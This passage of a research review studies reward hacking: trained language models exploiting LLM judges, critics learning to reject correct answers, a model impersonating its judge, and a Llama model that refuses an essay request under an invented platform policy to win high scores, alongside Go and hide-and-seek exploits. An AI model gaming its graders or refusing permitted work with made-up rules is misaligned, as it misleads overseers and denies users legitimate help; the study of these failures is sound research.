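If the model had only learned the quirks of one judge, a different judge should have caught the errors. Zhou showed the same answers to judges from other developers, to larger judges, and to a panel that accepted an answer only if all three of its members did:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
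| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the panel's best run. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, it would have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 48%. It accepted more because the judges tended to miss the same errors, and it was hardly stricter than Llama alone.

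Using the panel as the reward raised the share of the model's wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a Qwen3 14B judge not used in training from 56% to 85%. Zhou gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose all the judges respond to the same quality, plausibility, and each is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it is. Then the panel is too, under any voting rule where an extra vote to accept can't hurt an answer. The argument depends on the judges all responding to the same quality, which is probably not completely true, since Llama's acceptance rate rose much less than the others'.

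Judges on a panel can also wrongly reject the same correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know" for half a point. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. The Llama model trained on its verdicts then refused 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly, including one about the capital of the Roman Empire. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, rejected ten or eleven of the same twelve answers, and the two models trained with it stopped giving 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) makes the general point that models can agree because they share a bias.

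### How far the judge can drift from the truth

The gap between the judge's pass rate and the model's true accuracy depends on both kinds of error:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate − accuracy × false rejection rate

Before training, Zhou's judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of correct ones. The formula gives 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.507, which matches the measured gap of 0.716 − 0.209.

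A false acceptance rate can't be higher than 1, so the gap can't be larger than 1 − accuracy. Zhou uses the accuracy before training, which gives a ceiling of 0.791. The gap after training was 0.735, or 93% of the ceiling. The bound is almost trivial, since no judge can pass more than all of the answers, but it shows which models have room to exploit a judge. When the 4B model could reason at length on a related set of problems, it got 84% right. The ceiling was then 0.164, and the gap reached only 0.086.

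The same formula limits a critic. A judge that rejects everything has a gap equal to minus the proposer's accuracy, so more false rejections are possible when the proposer is usually right. If the proposer is right 20% of the time, false acceptances can move the pass rate by up to 0.80 and false rejections by up to 0.20. If it is right 95% of the time, the limits are 0.05 and 0.95. Two games with equally error-prone judges could therefore favour different players just because one proposer is better at the task. This fits the earlier debates between Qwen models, where the proposer had largely mastered its problems and the critic exploited the judge.

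### Making the judge commit to an answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer if unsure. On the 128-question set, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and accepted the model's answer only if the two matched. The judge could see the model's answer throughout. False acceptances fell to 1.2%, and the judge's own answer was right 97% of the time. With the Llama judge, false acceptances fell to 3.5%.

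The two versions differ both in the order of the steps and in how the verdict is reached. In the second, the verdict comes from comparing two answers, so the judge no longer gives an opinion. Some of the improvement may come from that change, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the new order.

Under this rule, the judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake independently, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed the share of those problems that it gets wrong itself. The Qwen judge solved 93% of the problems when it couldn't see the model's answer, which puts the limit at about 7%. When it was merely told to solve the problem and could still see the answer, the rate was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so the answer must have influenced it heavily. Being able to solve a problem evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment of someone else's solution.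 *S2J* (2025) measures this weakness as how often a model misjudges problems it can solve, and describes a training method that reduced it by 16.2%.

The rule also worked as a reward. When Zhou repeated the training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This prevented exploitation, but the model's accuracy in mathematics hardly changed.

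A panel can work in the same way. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), Ning Liu has several models each solve the problem and then checks how far their answers agree, instead of asking them to grade a finished answer. The models therefore see no finished answer that could sway them, though mistakes they share can still mislead the panel.

### Where commitment stops working

Committing to an answer first doesn't help a judge that can't solve the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems using best-of-N, with a model writing 16 programs per problem and a judge picking the one it rated highest. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge passed its chosen programs at a rate 0.588 higher than the share that passed the hidden tests. Making it commit first raised that gap to 0.637. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first lowered the gap from 0.378 to 0.227. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than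 the 8-billion-parameter one.

If a weak judge must commit to its own answer before reading the critique, and can accept only solutions that match it, the judge will also reject correct solutions. In the debates of Kenton and colleagues, the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems alone, so under this rule it would probably reject about a third of the correct solutions, and more on the hardest problems. The proposer would lose reward whenever it was right and the judge was wrong, which happens more often as the proposer overtakes the judge. Debate is meant to help a judge in that position, but under this rule the critique can't change the verdict, even though neither player can exploit the judge.

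The method also needs answers that can be compared exactly, and two good essays on the same subject will hardly ever match. For tasks like essay writing, *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* found that weaker judges became much more accurate when they could consult a reference answer from a stronger model. This helps only if a stronger model or a person can supply the reference.

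A referee built without an answer key can still work. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check each step of mathematical solutions 16 times, then trained a reward model on the majority votes. A model trained with this reward averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for one trained on true final answers. The reward model may have helped by checking the reasoning as well as the answer. Rahman and colleagues still had to find and fix ways the trained model exploited the reward model.

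### Judges that reason before scoring

Judges of essays, advice and other open-ended writing can reason before giving a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this prevents exploitation. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, as a stand-in for ground truth, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores it gave answers, from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training other models, and gpt-oss-120b scored those models' answers to new requests.

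Models trained with the non-reasoning judges ended up with nearly perfect scores from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Going by these scores alone, reasoning seemed to solve the problem, since both scores kept rising with the reasoning judges, and those from gpt-oss-120b rose especially quickly after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

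When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, a trained Llama model refused and said platform policy forbade it. It then added a marker suggesting that the response had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy banning the request. Liu, Yu and colleagues found the same strategy in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. It still worked on gpt-oss-120b after they rewrote the model's instructions to warn about it.

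The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which judged the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. The Llama model scored 89.6% there, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. But it scored only 39.1% on the test's hard prompts, and the other two models trained with reasoning judges didn't do as well on Arena-Hard.

The reasoning judges may have worked so well partly because they had copied gpt-oss-120b's blind spots along with its reasoning. A trick that fooled the smaller judge would then fool the larger one too. Reasoning judges trained without gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning support this explanation, because they led to the same rise and fall as the non-reasoning judges. More reasoning also helped, as the best judges wrote nearly 1,000 tokens before scoring, and a judge that wrote about 43 was much easier to exploit.

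The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training poorly predicted these results. The largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement, and the smaller of the two main reasoning judges scored 85.9. These scores came from ordinary answers, which didn't include the unusual ones that training later produced.

### Which player the errors favour

The players in these experiments could gain from the referee's false acceptances but not from its false rejections. In a debate, a judge that accepts plausible answers too easily should favour the proposer, and one that gives way to confident objections should favour the critic. This is an inference, since none of these experiments trained a proposer and a critic against judges with opposite biases.

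A judge's bias can depend on a few words in its instructions. Zhou gave the same programs to Llama 3.1 8B under a strict and a more lenient prompt, again with 16 programs per problem. Under the strict prompt, its pass rate for the chosen programs was about 11 percentage points too low. Under the lenient one it was 72 points too high. This suggests a direct test, in which the same debaters play by the same rules before one judge that has either a strict or a lenient prompt. If the judge's errors decide, the critic should exploit the strict version and the proposer the lenient one. (Llama could barely tell good programs from bad under either prompt, so the test would need a more capable judge.)

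The main objection is that the outcome can change even when the judge stays the same, so the judge's errors alone can't determine who exploits it. A lone proposer and an unrestricted critic both learned to exploit the judge that Kenton and colleagues used, but the same judge was fairly robust once the critic had a word limit. This judge could evidently make both kinds of error, and the rules affected which kind a player could provoke.

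A player may not find the errors at all. When Zhou repeated the self-grading experiment with Gemma 3 12B, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. The judge, the rules and the amount of training were the same in all five. Longer training might have brought the other two runs to the same point, but then "sufficiently trained" needs a definition that doesn't depend on the result.

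### Measuring the bias before training

A developer could estimate a judge's bias in advance by testing it on solutions to problems with known answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) recommends estimating a judge's error rates instead of treating its verdicts as truth, and allowing those rates to differ between kinds of output. For debate, the two most useful figures would be how often the judge accepts a wrong solution and how often it rejects a correct one after reading a false objection. The objections should be as long as the rules allow, because a judge that rejects a false objection of 100 words may accept one of 700.

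Zhou's risk score is the judge's false acceptance rate before training times the share of answers that are wrong. A matching score for the critic would be the false rejection rate times the share that are right. Suppose the proposer is right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 30% of wrong solutions and rejects 20% of correct ones after a false objection. The proposer's score is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the critic's is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the critic has more to gain even though the judge's false acceptance rate is higher. Nobody has tested this extension. If the proposer regularly came to dominate such games, that would count against the referee view.

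Error rates measured on ordinary text can also be misleading. Wang trained the same small model against seven judges, each set at the start to accept 80% of correct answers. At that point, the Llama 3.1 8B judge accepted 28% of wrong answers and the OLMo-2 7B judge accepted 27%. Late in training, they accepted 76% and 89%. Best-of-N sampling would better show what training can find, since the judge could choose the most convincing of 16 wrong solutions and the most damaging of 16 false objections.

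A judge's overall ability to tell right from wrong answers does seem to help predict how deeply it will be fooled. Across Wang's 12 combinations of model and judge, better judges were usually less deeply fooled. Wang also fixed a more elaborate predictor in advance and tested it on three new judges. It put them in the wrong order, while the simpler measure of ability put them in the right one. With only three judges, a random guess gets the order right one time in six, so this is weak evidence about which measure is better.

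Error rates also don't show whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, notes that the tests used to reward programming models accept the same wrong programs every time, so a model can repeatedly earn reward for them. Patterns that cover a whole category do more damage. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a model memorised the wrong answers that its judge rewarded but hardly carried the habit over to new questions. Yet when they changed one judge's verdicts on only the twelve former-state capitals, from all accepted to all rejected, refusals of new questions about such capitals rose from 5% to 90%.

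Proponents of this view advise counting a judge's rejections by category before training. In debate, the categories should include kinds of objection. If a judge sides with the critic whenever it calls a proof incomplete, the critic can use that objection against every proof. If the judge made as many mistakes but they were scattered, the critic would have no objection it could reuse so widely.

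## Is exploiting the rules different from exploiting the opponent?

In Go and in simulated physical games, the referee is a program that applies the same rules every time. Confident language can influence a language-model judge but not this kind of program. Players still win in ways that nobody intended, so these games help show how far the four explanations apply when the referee's rules never change.

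### Training an opponent for KataGo

KataGo, the Go program that Wang and colleagues attacked, combines a neural network with a look-ahead tree search, as AlphaZero does. Researchers measure search in visits per move, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it plays. KataGo learned by playing against itself, using the moves of both sides.

Wang and colleagues' adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. When looking ahead, a program of this kind normally predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, but Wang and colleagues had the adversary use KataGo's. This requires access to the network's outputs but not to its parameters.

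Only one player learns in this set-up, which makes it an extreme case of unequal learning speeds. The experiment can therefore show that training can find weaknesses in KataGo, but not which player would exploit the other first if both were learning.

The first successful adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too soon. Even without search, KataGo is about as strong as one of Europe's hundred best players. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the computing that went into KataGo.

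### The dispute over scoring

A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row, and each then scores the points they occupy or surround. Before scoring, human players agree which stones are dead, meaning they could not escape capture, and remove them. Tromp-Taylor rules, written for computer Go, omit this step. The program scores the board as it stands, so a dead stone counts unless it was captured during play, and an empty area that touches both colors belongs to neither player.

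The adversary secured one corner and left some doomed stones in KataGo's area. KataGo passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. The adversary scored its corner, while KataGo scored nothing for the area that still contained the adversary's stones. A person might well have passed in the same position and considered the game won.

Some people therefore suspected that KataGo passed because it had learned to play as humans do, or because of its settings. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the optional features for human-style play. KataGo had also trained on rules of this kind, and its network receives the rules in force as an input. The version of the rules they used even removed dead stones inside groups that the opponent could never capture before the score was counted.

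This answers the complaint about settings, but a milder version remains. KataGo trained on a random mixture of rule sets. Its creator, David Wu, estimated that the rules used in these games made up a few percent of the training data, or 10% to 20% counting rule sets that differ only in ways that don't matter here. KataGo could have learned a habit that is harmless under most rules and kept it under these.

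That would still be KataGo's mistake. The rest of the dispute is about which result counts as correct. If it is the result under the rules in force, the referee made no error and the adversary exploited KataGo. But if the correct result is the one two experienced players would have agreed on, the scoring program picked the wrong winner and the adversary exploited the referee. The rules in force seem the better standard, because KataGo was rewarded in training for winning under them.

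The trick also fits the turn-order view unusually well, because the adversary's pass ends the game before KataGo can capture the dead stones.

### An attack that doesn't depend on scoring

Wang and colleagues next changed KataGo's code to let it pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory that would stay safe even if it never played there again. The passing trick no longer worked at all. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly. The defended version won 456 of 1,000 games against the ordinary one without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

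They then trained a new adversary against the defended version. This was the cyclic adversary, which captures ring-shaped groups.

| Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Wins against ordinary KataGo | Wins against defended KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | No search | 99.9% | 0% |
| Cyclic | No search | 100% | 100% |
| Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Cyclic | 1 million | 82% | – |
| Cyclic | 10 million | 72% | – |

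The figures for 1 million and 10 million visits come from 50 games each, so they could be off by ten points or more. But search is not a practical defense, because 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

The scoring convention can't explain these wins, because the adversary captures a large group, which shifts the score decisively under any sensible scoring rule. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

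People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time on a public server, without computer help. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional almost certain to win.

The cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU days to train, about 14% of KataGo's own training and 109 times as much as the passing adversary.

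### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began playing 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. Later networks nearly always beat the original adversary. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU days, it won 47% of its games against one of these networks at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others. In one of these, KataGo and an adversary took turns to train against each other for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, in place of the convolutional network that KataGo uses. A convolutional network processes the board in small neighborhoods, which some people suspected was why KataGo misjudged large rings. Newly trained attacks beat all three defenses:

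| Defense | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
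| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. Training the separate attack took less than 5% of the computing used to train the program it beat, but the attack won only 4% of games once that program had 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, reports that the cyclic attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits.

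The gift attack does rely on a rule, but the rule works as intended and the mistake is KataGo's. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then has to capture one back. The superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, makes the recapture illegal, and the adversary brings a dead group back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marks every move the rule forbids. According to Tseng and colleagues, the gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without superko.

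Other designs may help somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) interleaves transformer layers with more conventional ones and significantly reduced the original cyclic attack's average success rate from 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues note that a hybrid network of this kind is more robust but still misjudges some cyclic positions. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly because of the added examples. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved because there are too many variations to cover by hand.

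In the nine-round experiment, the side that had trained most recently usually won, which resembles a last-mover advantage over rounds of training instead of turns in a game. Each adversary could usually beat the version of KataGo it had trained against, and the next version of KataGo, with at least 16 visits, could usually beat that adversary. Neither side had forgotten its earlier opponents, unlike the discriminators that forget old fakes.

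### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained hiders and seekers together, in teams of one to three, in a physics simulator with movable boxes, ramps and walls. Hiders earned +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. Seekers earned the opposite. Any agent that went too far outside an 18-meter square got −10.

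A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody earns a reward for hiding or seeking, so the hiders have time to prepare. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Nothing rewards them for using the objects, but they went through six stages:

| Strategy | Team | Games played in training |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
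| Building shelters out of boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Climbing in with a ramp | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Riding a box to the shelter | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | After box riding |

(A separate measurement put the fourth stage at 132 million games, so the counts are approximate.)

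Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps. But the simulator lets agents push themselves even when they aren't touching the ground. A seeker could bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, then grab the box and "surf" it to the shelter.

### Which team found which flaw

Box surfing wasn't the only flaw that the agents used. OpenAI's own post about the work says that agents quite often exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways. The technology site Packt Hub repeats OpenAI's list of examples, which includes two for each team:

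| Exploit | Team | When it appeared | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfing on boxes | Seekers | About 380 million games | Hiders lock the boxes first |
| Running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, to launch upward | Seekers | No time given | Hiders could lock the ramps out of reach |
| Forcing ramps out of the arena through faulty contact physics | Hiders | No time given | Little, once the ramps are gone |
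| Taking a box and running away with it endlessly | Hiders | Rarely, without a penalty for leaving | The designers' penalty |

Both teams therefore exploited the simulator. The same physics applied to everyone, but only the seekers had much use for getting over walls, and only the hiders gained from removing ramps. This fits the view that each role benefits from a different kind of error. Learning speed explains less, since all agents shared the same parameters in the reported experiments. The rewards for hiding and seeking are zero-sum, so the payoffs don't favor either team's exploits.

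An exploit seems to last when the opponent has no good counter-move. The hiders learned to counter box surfing by locking every box, but their average reward kept falling. Baker and colleagues think this happened because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

In another version of the game, three hiders had to protect 50 food pellets from two seekers, who again couldn't move during the preparation phase. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and boxed them in, which left the seekers with no counter-move.

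The rule that froze the seekers was enough for the hiders to win without a bug in the physics. This result also doesn't fit the turn-order view well, because the hiders moved first and had trapped the seekers by the time they could move. Whether a player can reply probably matters more than who goes last, and speaking last in a debate is one way to prevent a reply.

Two checks help separate exploiting the rules from exploiting the opponent. A developer can correct the suspected flaw in the rules and see whether the player still wins, or keep the rules and bring in a more competent opponent. The cyclic attack works under any scoring convention but fails against amateurs, so it exploits KataGo. Running out of the arena no longer helps the player once there is a penalty for it, so it exploits the simulator. Human-style scoring would defeat the passing trick, but amateurs also defeat it, so the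 checks don't settle which kind of exploit it is, which is probably why people still argue about it.

### Penalties, rule changes and random worlds

A penalty for leaving the arena is easy to add, but it deals only with flaws that the designers already know about. In the food game, hiders also received a penalty for getting too close to the walls after the preparation phase. They still learned to trap the seekers, but it took about 70 billion samples of experience, compared with 35 billion without the penalty. When the penalty applied throughout the game, it took 140 billion, and the hiders got the same result by staying near the center and pushing the seekers away with a long box.

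Changing the rules works better when an exploit depends on one kind of move. Wang and colleagues could restrict passing without making KataGo much weaker. The cyclic attack consists of ordinary legal moves, so banning it would change Go itself. In the food game, letting the seekers move from the start would prevent the trap but also take away the hiders' time to build.

Random worlds stop players from relying on a particular layout, and they protect best against flaws that differ from one world to the next. In hide-and-seek they also led to richer strategies. Baker and colleagues saw all six stages with random walls, four when they removed the walls but kept everything else random, and two when they fixed everything. But box surfing appeared even in the most varied worlds, because the same physics applied in all of them. KataGo was still vulnerable to the passing trick after training on randomly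 chosen rules.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a training method for two-player games that chooses environments and opponents together, because an opponent may be dangerous only in certain environments.

Designers may also have less time to notice a flaw when the players already know a lot. In *AgentGarten* (2026), agents built on a pretrained model play one-against-one hide-and-seek and write down lessons after each round of five games. Hiders were building shelters by the fourth round, and seekers were using ramps by the tenth, within about 50 games. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 100 million games in OpenAI's experiment, because OpenAI's agents started with no knowledge of objects or tools.

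### Populations and dedicated exploiters

None of these measures deals with the main weakness of ordinary self-play, which is that a player meets only opponents like itself. If both sides wrongly believe that a ring-shaped group is safe, neither tries to capture it, and neither learns to defend it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this is part of KataGo's problem. Wu gives a compatible account in the Go Magic interview: rings are rare in the training games, and a rule of thumb that works for ordinary groups gives the wrong answer for them.

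Researchers measure a player's weakness by its exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent earns against it than against perfect play. Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Perfect play holds any opponent to an average of zero. Against a player who chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, always playing paper earns

0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.20 × (−1) = 0.30

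so the exploitability is 0.30. In Go, nobody can calculate the best possible opponent, and a trained adversary shows only that the exploitability is at least a certain amount. A failed attack doesn't prove that a program is safe.

Rock-paper-scissors is also non-transitive, which means that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Self-play in such a game can cycle without the player becoming any harder to beat. Wang and colleagues' results show a similar cycle in Go, where KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary that beats KataGo. These results count against earlier researchers' claim that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger, which would make cycling less of a worry for superhuman programs.

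A population reduces the problem by keeping many opponents in training at once. In a method called policy-space response oracles, each new player trains against a mixture of the earlier ones. With rock, paper and scissors all in the population, a player that can beat only one of them no longer does well. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league that included exploiters, which were players trained to find weaknesses in the main players. The main players then trained against these exploiters.

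Wang and colleagues suggest that such methods may be more robust than self-play but require more computing. The nine-round experiment of Tseng and colleagues gives some idea of how much, although it used one adversary at a time instead of a population. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. All nine adversaries also used some form of the cyclic attack, so all that computing gave KataGo little variety to train against. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing, and they propose looking for faster ways to generate attacks so that a program can train against many more of them.

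## Does the opponent have to be trained, and trained separately?

Training an opponent takes computing power, and the opponent may itself learn to exploit the referee. In the Gemini debates of Kenton and colleagues, a trained critic stopped the proposer from impersonating the judge, but without a word limit the critic learned to win against correct solutions. The speed and payoff views disagree about whether a developer should leave the critic untrained to avoid this. On the speed view, that is a mistake because a fixed critic falls behind and the proposer eventually learns to get past it. On the payoff view, a fixed critic is safer because no reward trains it to attack correct solutions.

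Developers who do train both sides face another choice, which is whether to put both roles in one network or give each its own.

### A fixed critic under best-of-N

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied fixed critics without training any model. It applied best-of-N to both players. For each solution, the critic picked the critique that hurt it most, and the proposer then picked the solution that held up best against its critique.

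In a small invented example, a model builds a tree of three solutions to a problem and two critiques of each solution. Only solution A is correct. The judge's score is the probability it gives to the solution being right.

| Solution | No critique | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Average of the two | Best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.675 |
| B, wrong but persuasive | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
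| C, wrong | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

A best-of-2 critic draws two critiques at random, with replacement, and keeps the more damaging one. B therefore gets the lower of its two scores three times in four, so its value is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.35.

The proposer does the same with solutions, except that it keeps the highest value. If it draws n times from a pool of N, it picks the solution ranked k-th from the bottom with probability

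(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

Without a critic, A ranks second, so k is 2. A proposer picks A a third of the time if it draws once, but with probability (2/3)^10 − (1/3)^10, or about 2%, if it draws ten times. The average score rises from 0.63 to 0.80 with the extra draws, so the proposer is exploiting the judge. With the critiques included, A ranks first, and a proposer that draws ten times picks it 98% of the time.

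Optimising the critic lowers B's value from 0.50 to 0.35, but A was already ahead, so the proposer's accuracy doesn't change. If B's critiques instead left scores of 0.95 and 0.50, B would average 0.725 and beat A. A best-of-2 critic would then lower B's value to about 0.61, below A's. A stronger critic therefore improves the proposer's accuracy only when it changes which solution scores highest.

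In the real experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 played proposer and critic, and the main judge was the weaker Qwen3.6-35B, which answered with a single word. Arcadia Alignment sampled 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques per solution and 20 rebuttals per critique, which cost about $500 per question. The cost limited the main experiment to 28 questions from competitive programming, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, and theorem proving in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Sonnet could solve each question some of the time, but no more than 60% of the time.

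When the proposer had only the judge to satisfy, more optimisation made its programs less accurate but raised its accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced exploitation in programming and in Lean. A rebuttal raised accuracy further in programming and on the puzzles but lowered it in Lean. Some of these effects could come from using more text, so the researchers also let a lone proposer think at greater length, up to the length of the longest debate. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but not on Lean proofs.

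Optimising the critic made almost no difference to average accuracy in any domain, though the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small effect. But on five of the ten programming questions, a more heavily optimised critic helped, mostly because it more often produced a specific input on which the program would fail.

One of these critiques correctly rejected the program but got the arithmetic wrong. The program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. The true value is 5, because it takes one step to reach either neighbour and then four more on average to reach the other. The winning critique put the value at 4, and the judge then gave the program no chance of being correct. A weaker critique calculated 6, decided that the formula matched, and left the program with a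 59% chance. Selection had rewarded the critic for a confident counterexample, which led the judge to the right answer here but might not in other cases.

### How fixed was the fixed critic?

The "unoptimised" critic in this experiment was stronger than a single untrained critique because its effect on a solution is averaged over 50 critiques, as in the table's fifth column. A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post separated the benefit of averaging over more critiques from that of choosing the most damaging ones. Averaging had a large effect, but choosing had very little except in programming debates with a rebuttal. A developer who used one fixed critique per solution during training would lose most of the averaging.

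The prompt also forbade the critic to concede. Training pushed the Gemini critic towards the same behaviour even when it was prompted to be honest. So the best-of-N experiment compares two adversarial critics, one of them more selective, and doesn't show how a fixed critic that often concedes would do.

### Long training against a frozen critic

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues also tried debates with frozen critics. The results were similar to or worse than those of a lone proposer, and they conclude that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. That conclusion seems too strong for a preliminary trial, but there is good reason to expect the result. If neither the critic nor the judge changes, they amount to one frozen referee. The proposer can learn which mistakes this critic misses and which objections this judge ignores, just as it learned the weaknesses of the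 judge alone.

Best-of-N is a poor test of that kind of learning, because it can only choose among texts that the untrained model already writes. If the model uses some trick once in 10,000 solutions, a pool of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of containing it. Reinforcement learning can make the trick a little more common each time it succeeds, and carry it over from one question to the next. The lone Gemini proposer went from writing ordinary solutions to impersonating the judge in nearly all of its solutions, a change that best-of-20 could hardly have produced. Arcadia Alignment makes a similar point about "universal" tricks, and suggests that an optimised critic may become useful only once the proposer has started to exploit the fixed one. In some of its results, accuracy with a critic was starting to fall at the highest levels of optimisation.

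### When the critic knows no more than the judge

The frozen critic may also have had little useful to tell the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer and nobody replies. Their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* added mathematics to the original code and logic problems and covered eight combinations of models and subject. Debate raised the judge's accuracy by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in five of them and by at most 1.5 points in the other three.

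In all five pairings in the original paper, checking an answer was easier for the model than producing one, yet two of the pairings gained nothing from debate. In one of those two, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the critic and gpt-oss-20b the judge, and the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong programs. The judge also did less checking of its own once it had a critique to read. It had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% in debate.

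Even judges that gained from debate relied heavily on the critic. In programming, Qwen3.5-35B judged 88% of cases correctly when its critic was right, but only 47% when its critic was wrong. The second group probably contained harder problems, which would explain part of the gap. The post still suggests that the judge often accepts the critic's verdict without checking it. This does little harm while the critic has no reason to mislead, but a critic trained with a reward for every rejection could exploit it.

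The critic in these experiments could agree with the proposer if it thought the answer was right. A commenter objected that this setup is a "scaffolded grader" and doesn't test adversarial debate. The objection is fair, so the result applies only to fixed critics that are trying to be accurate.

This condition could explain the frozen-critic result. The Gemini policy began training slightly worse than its judge at solving the problems. If the frozen critic was about as good as the untrained policy, it should help little under Elasky and colleagues' condition. Training could then help by giving the critic knowledge that the judge lacks. But knowledge isn't enough to persuade a judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions accurately when that was its whole task, but improved only slowly when it had to persuade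 the frozen judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was hard to sway or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

### Reconciling the results

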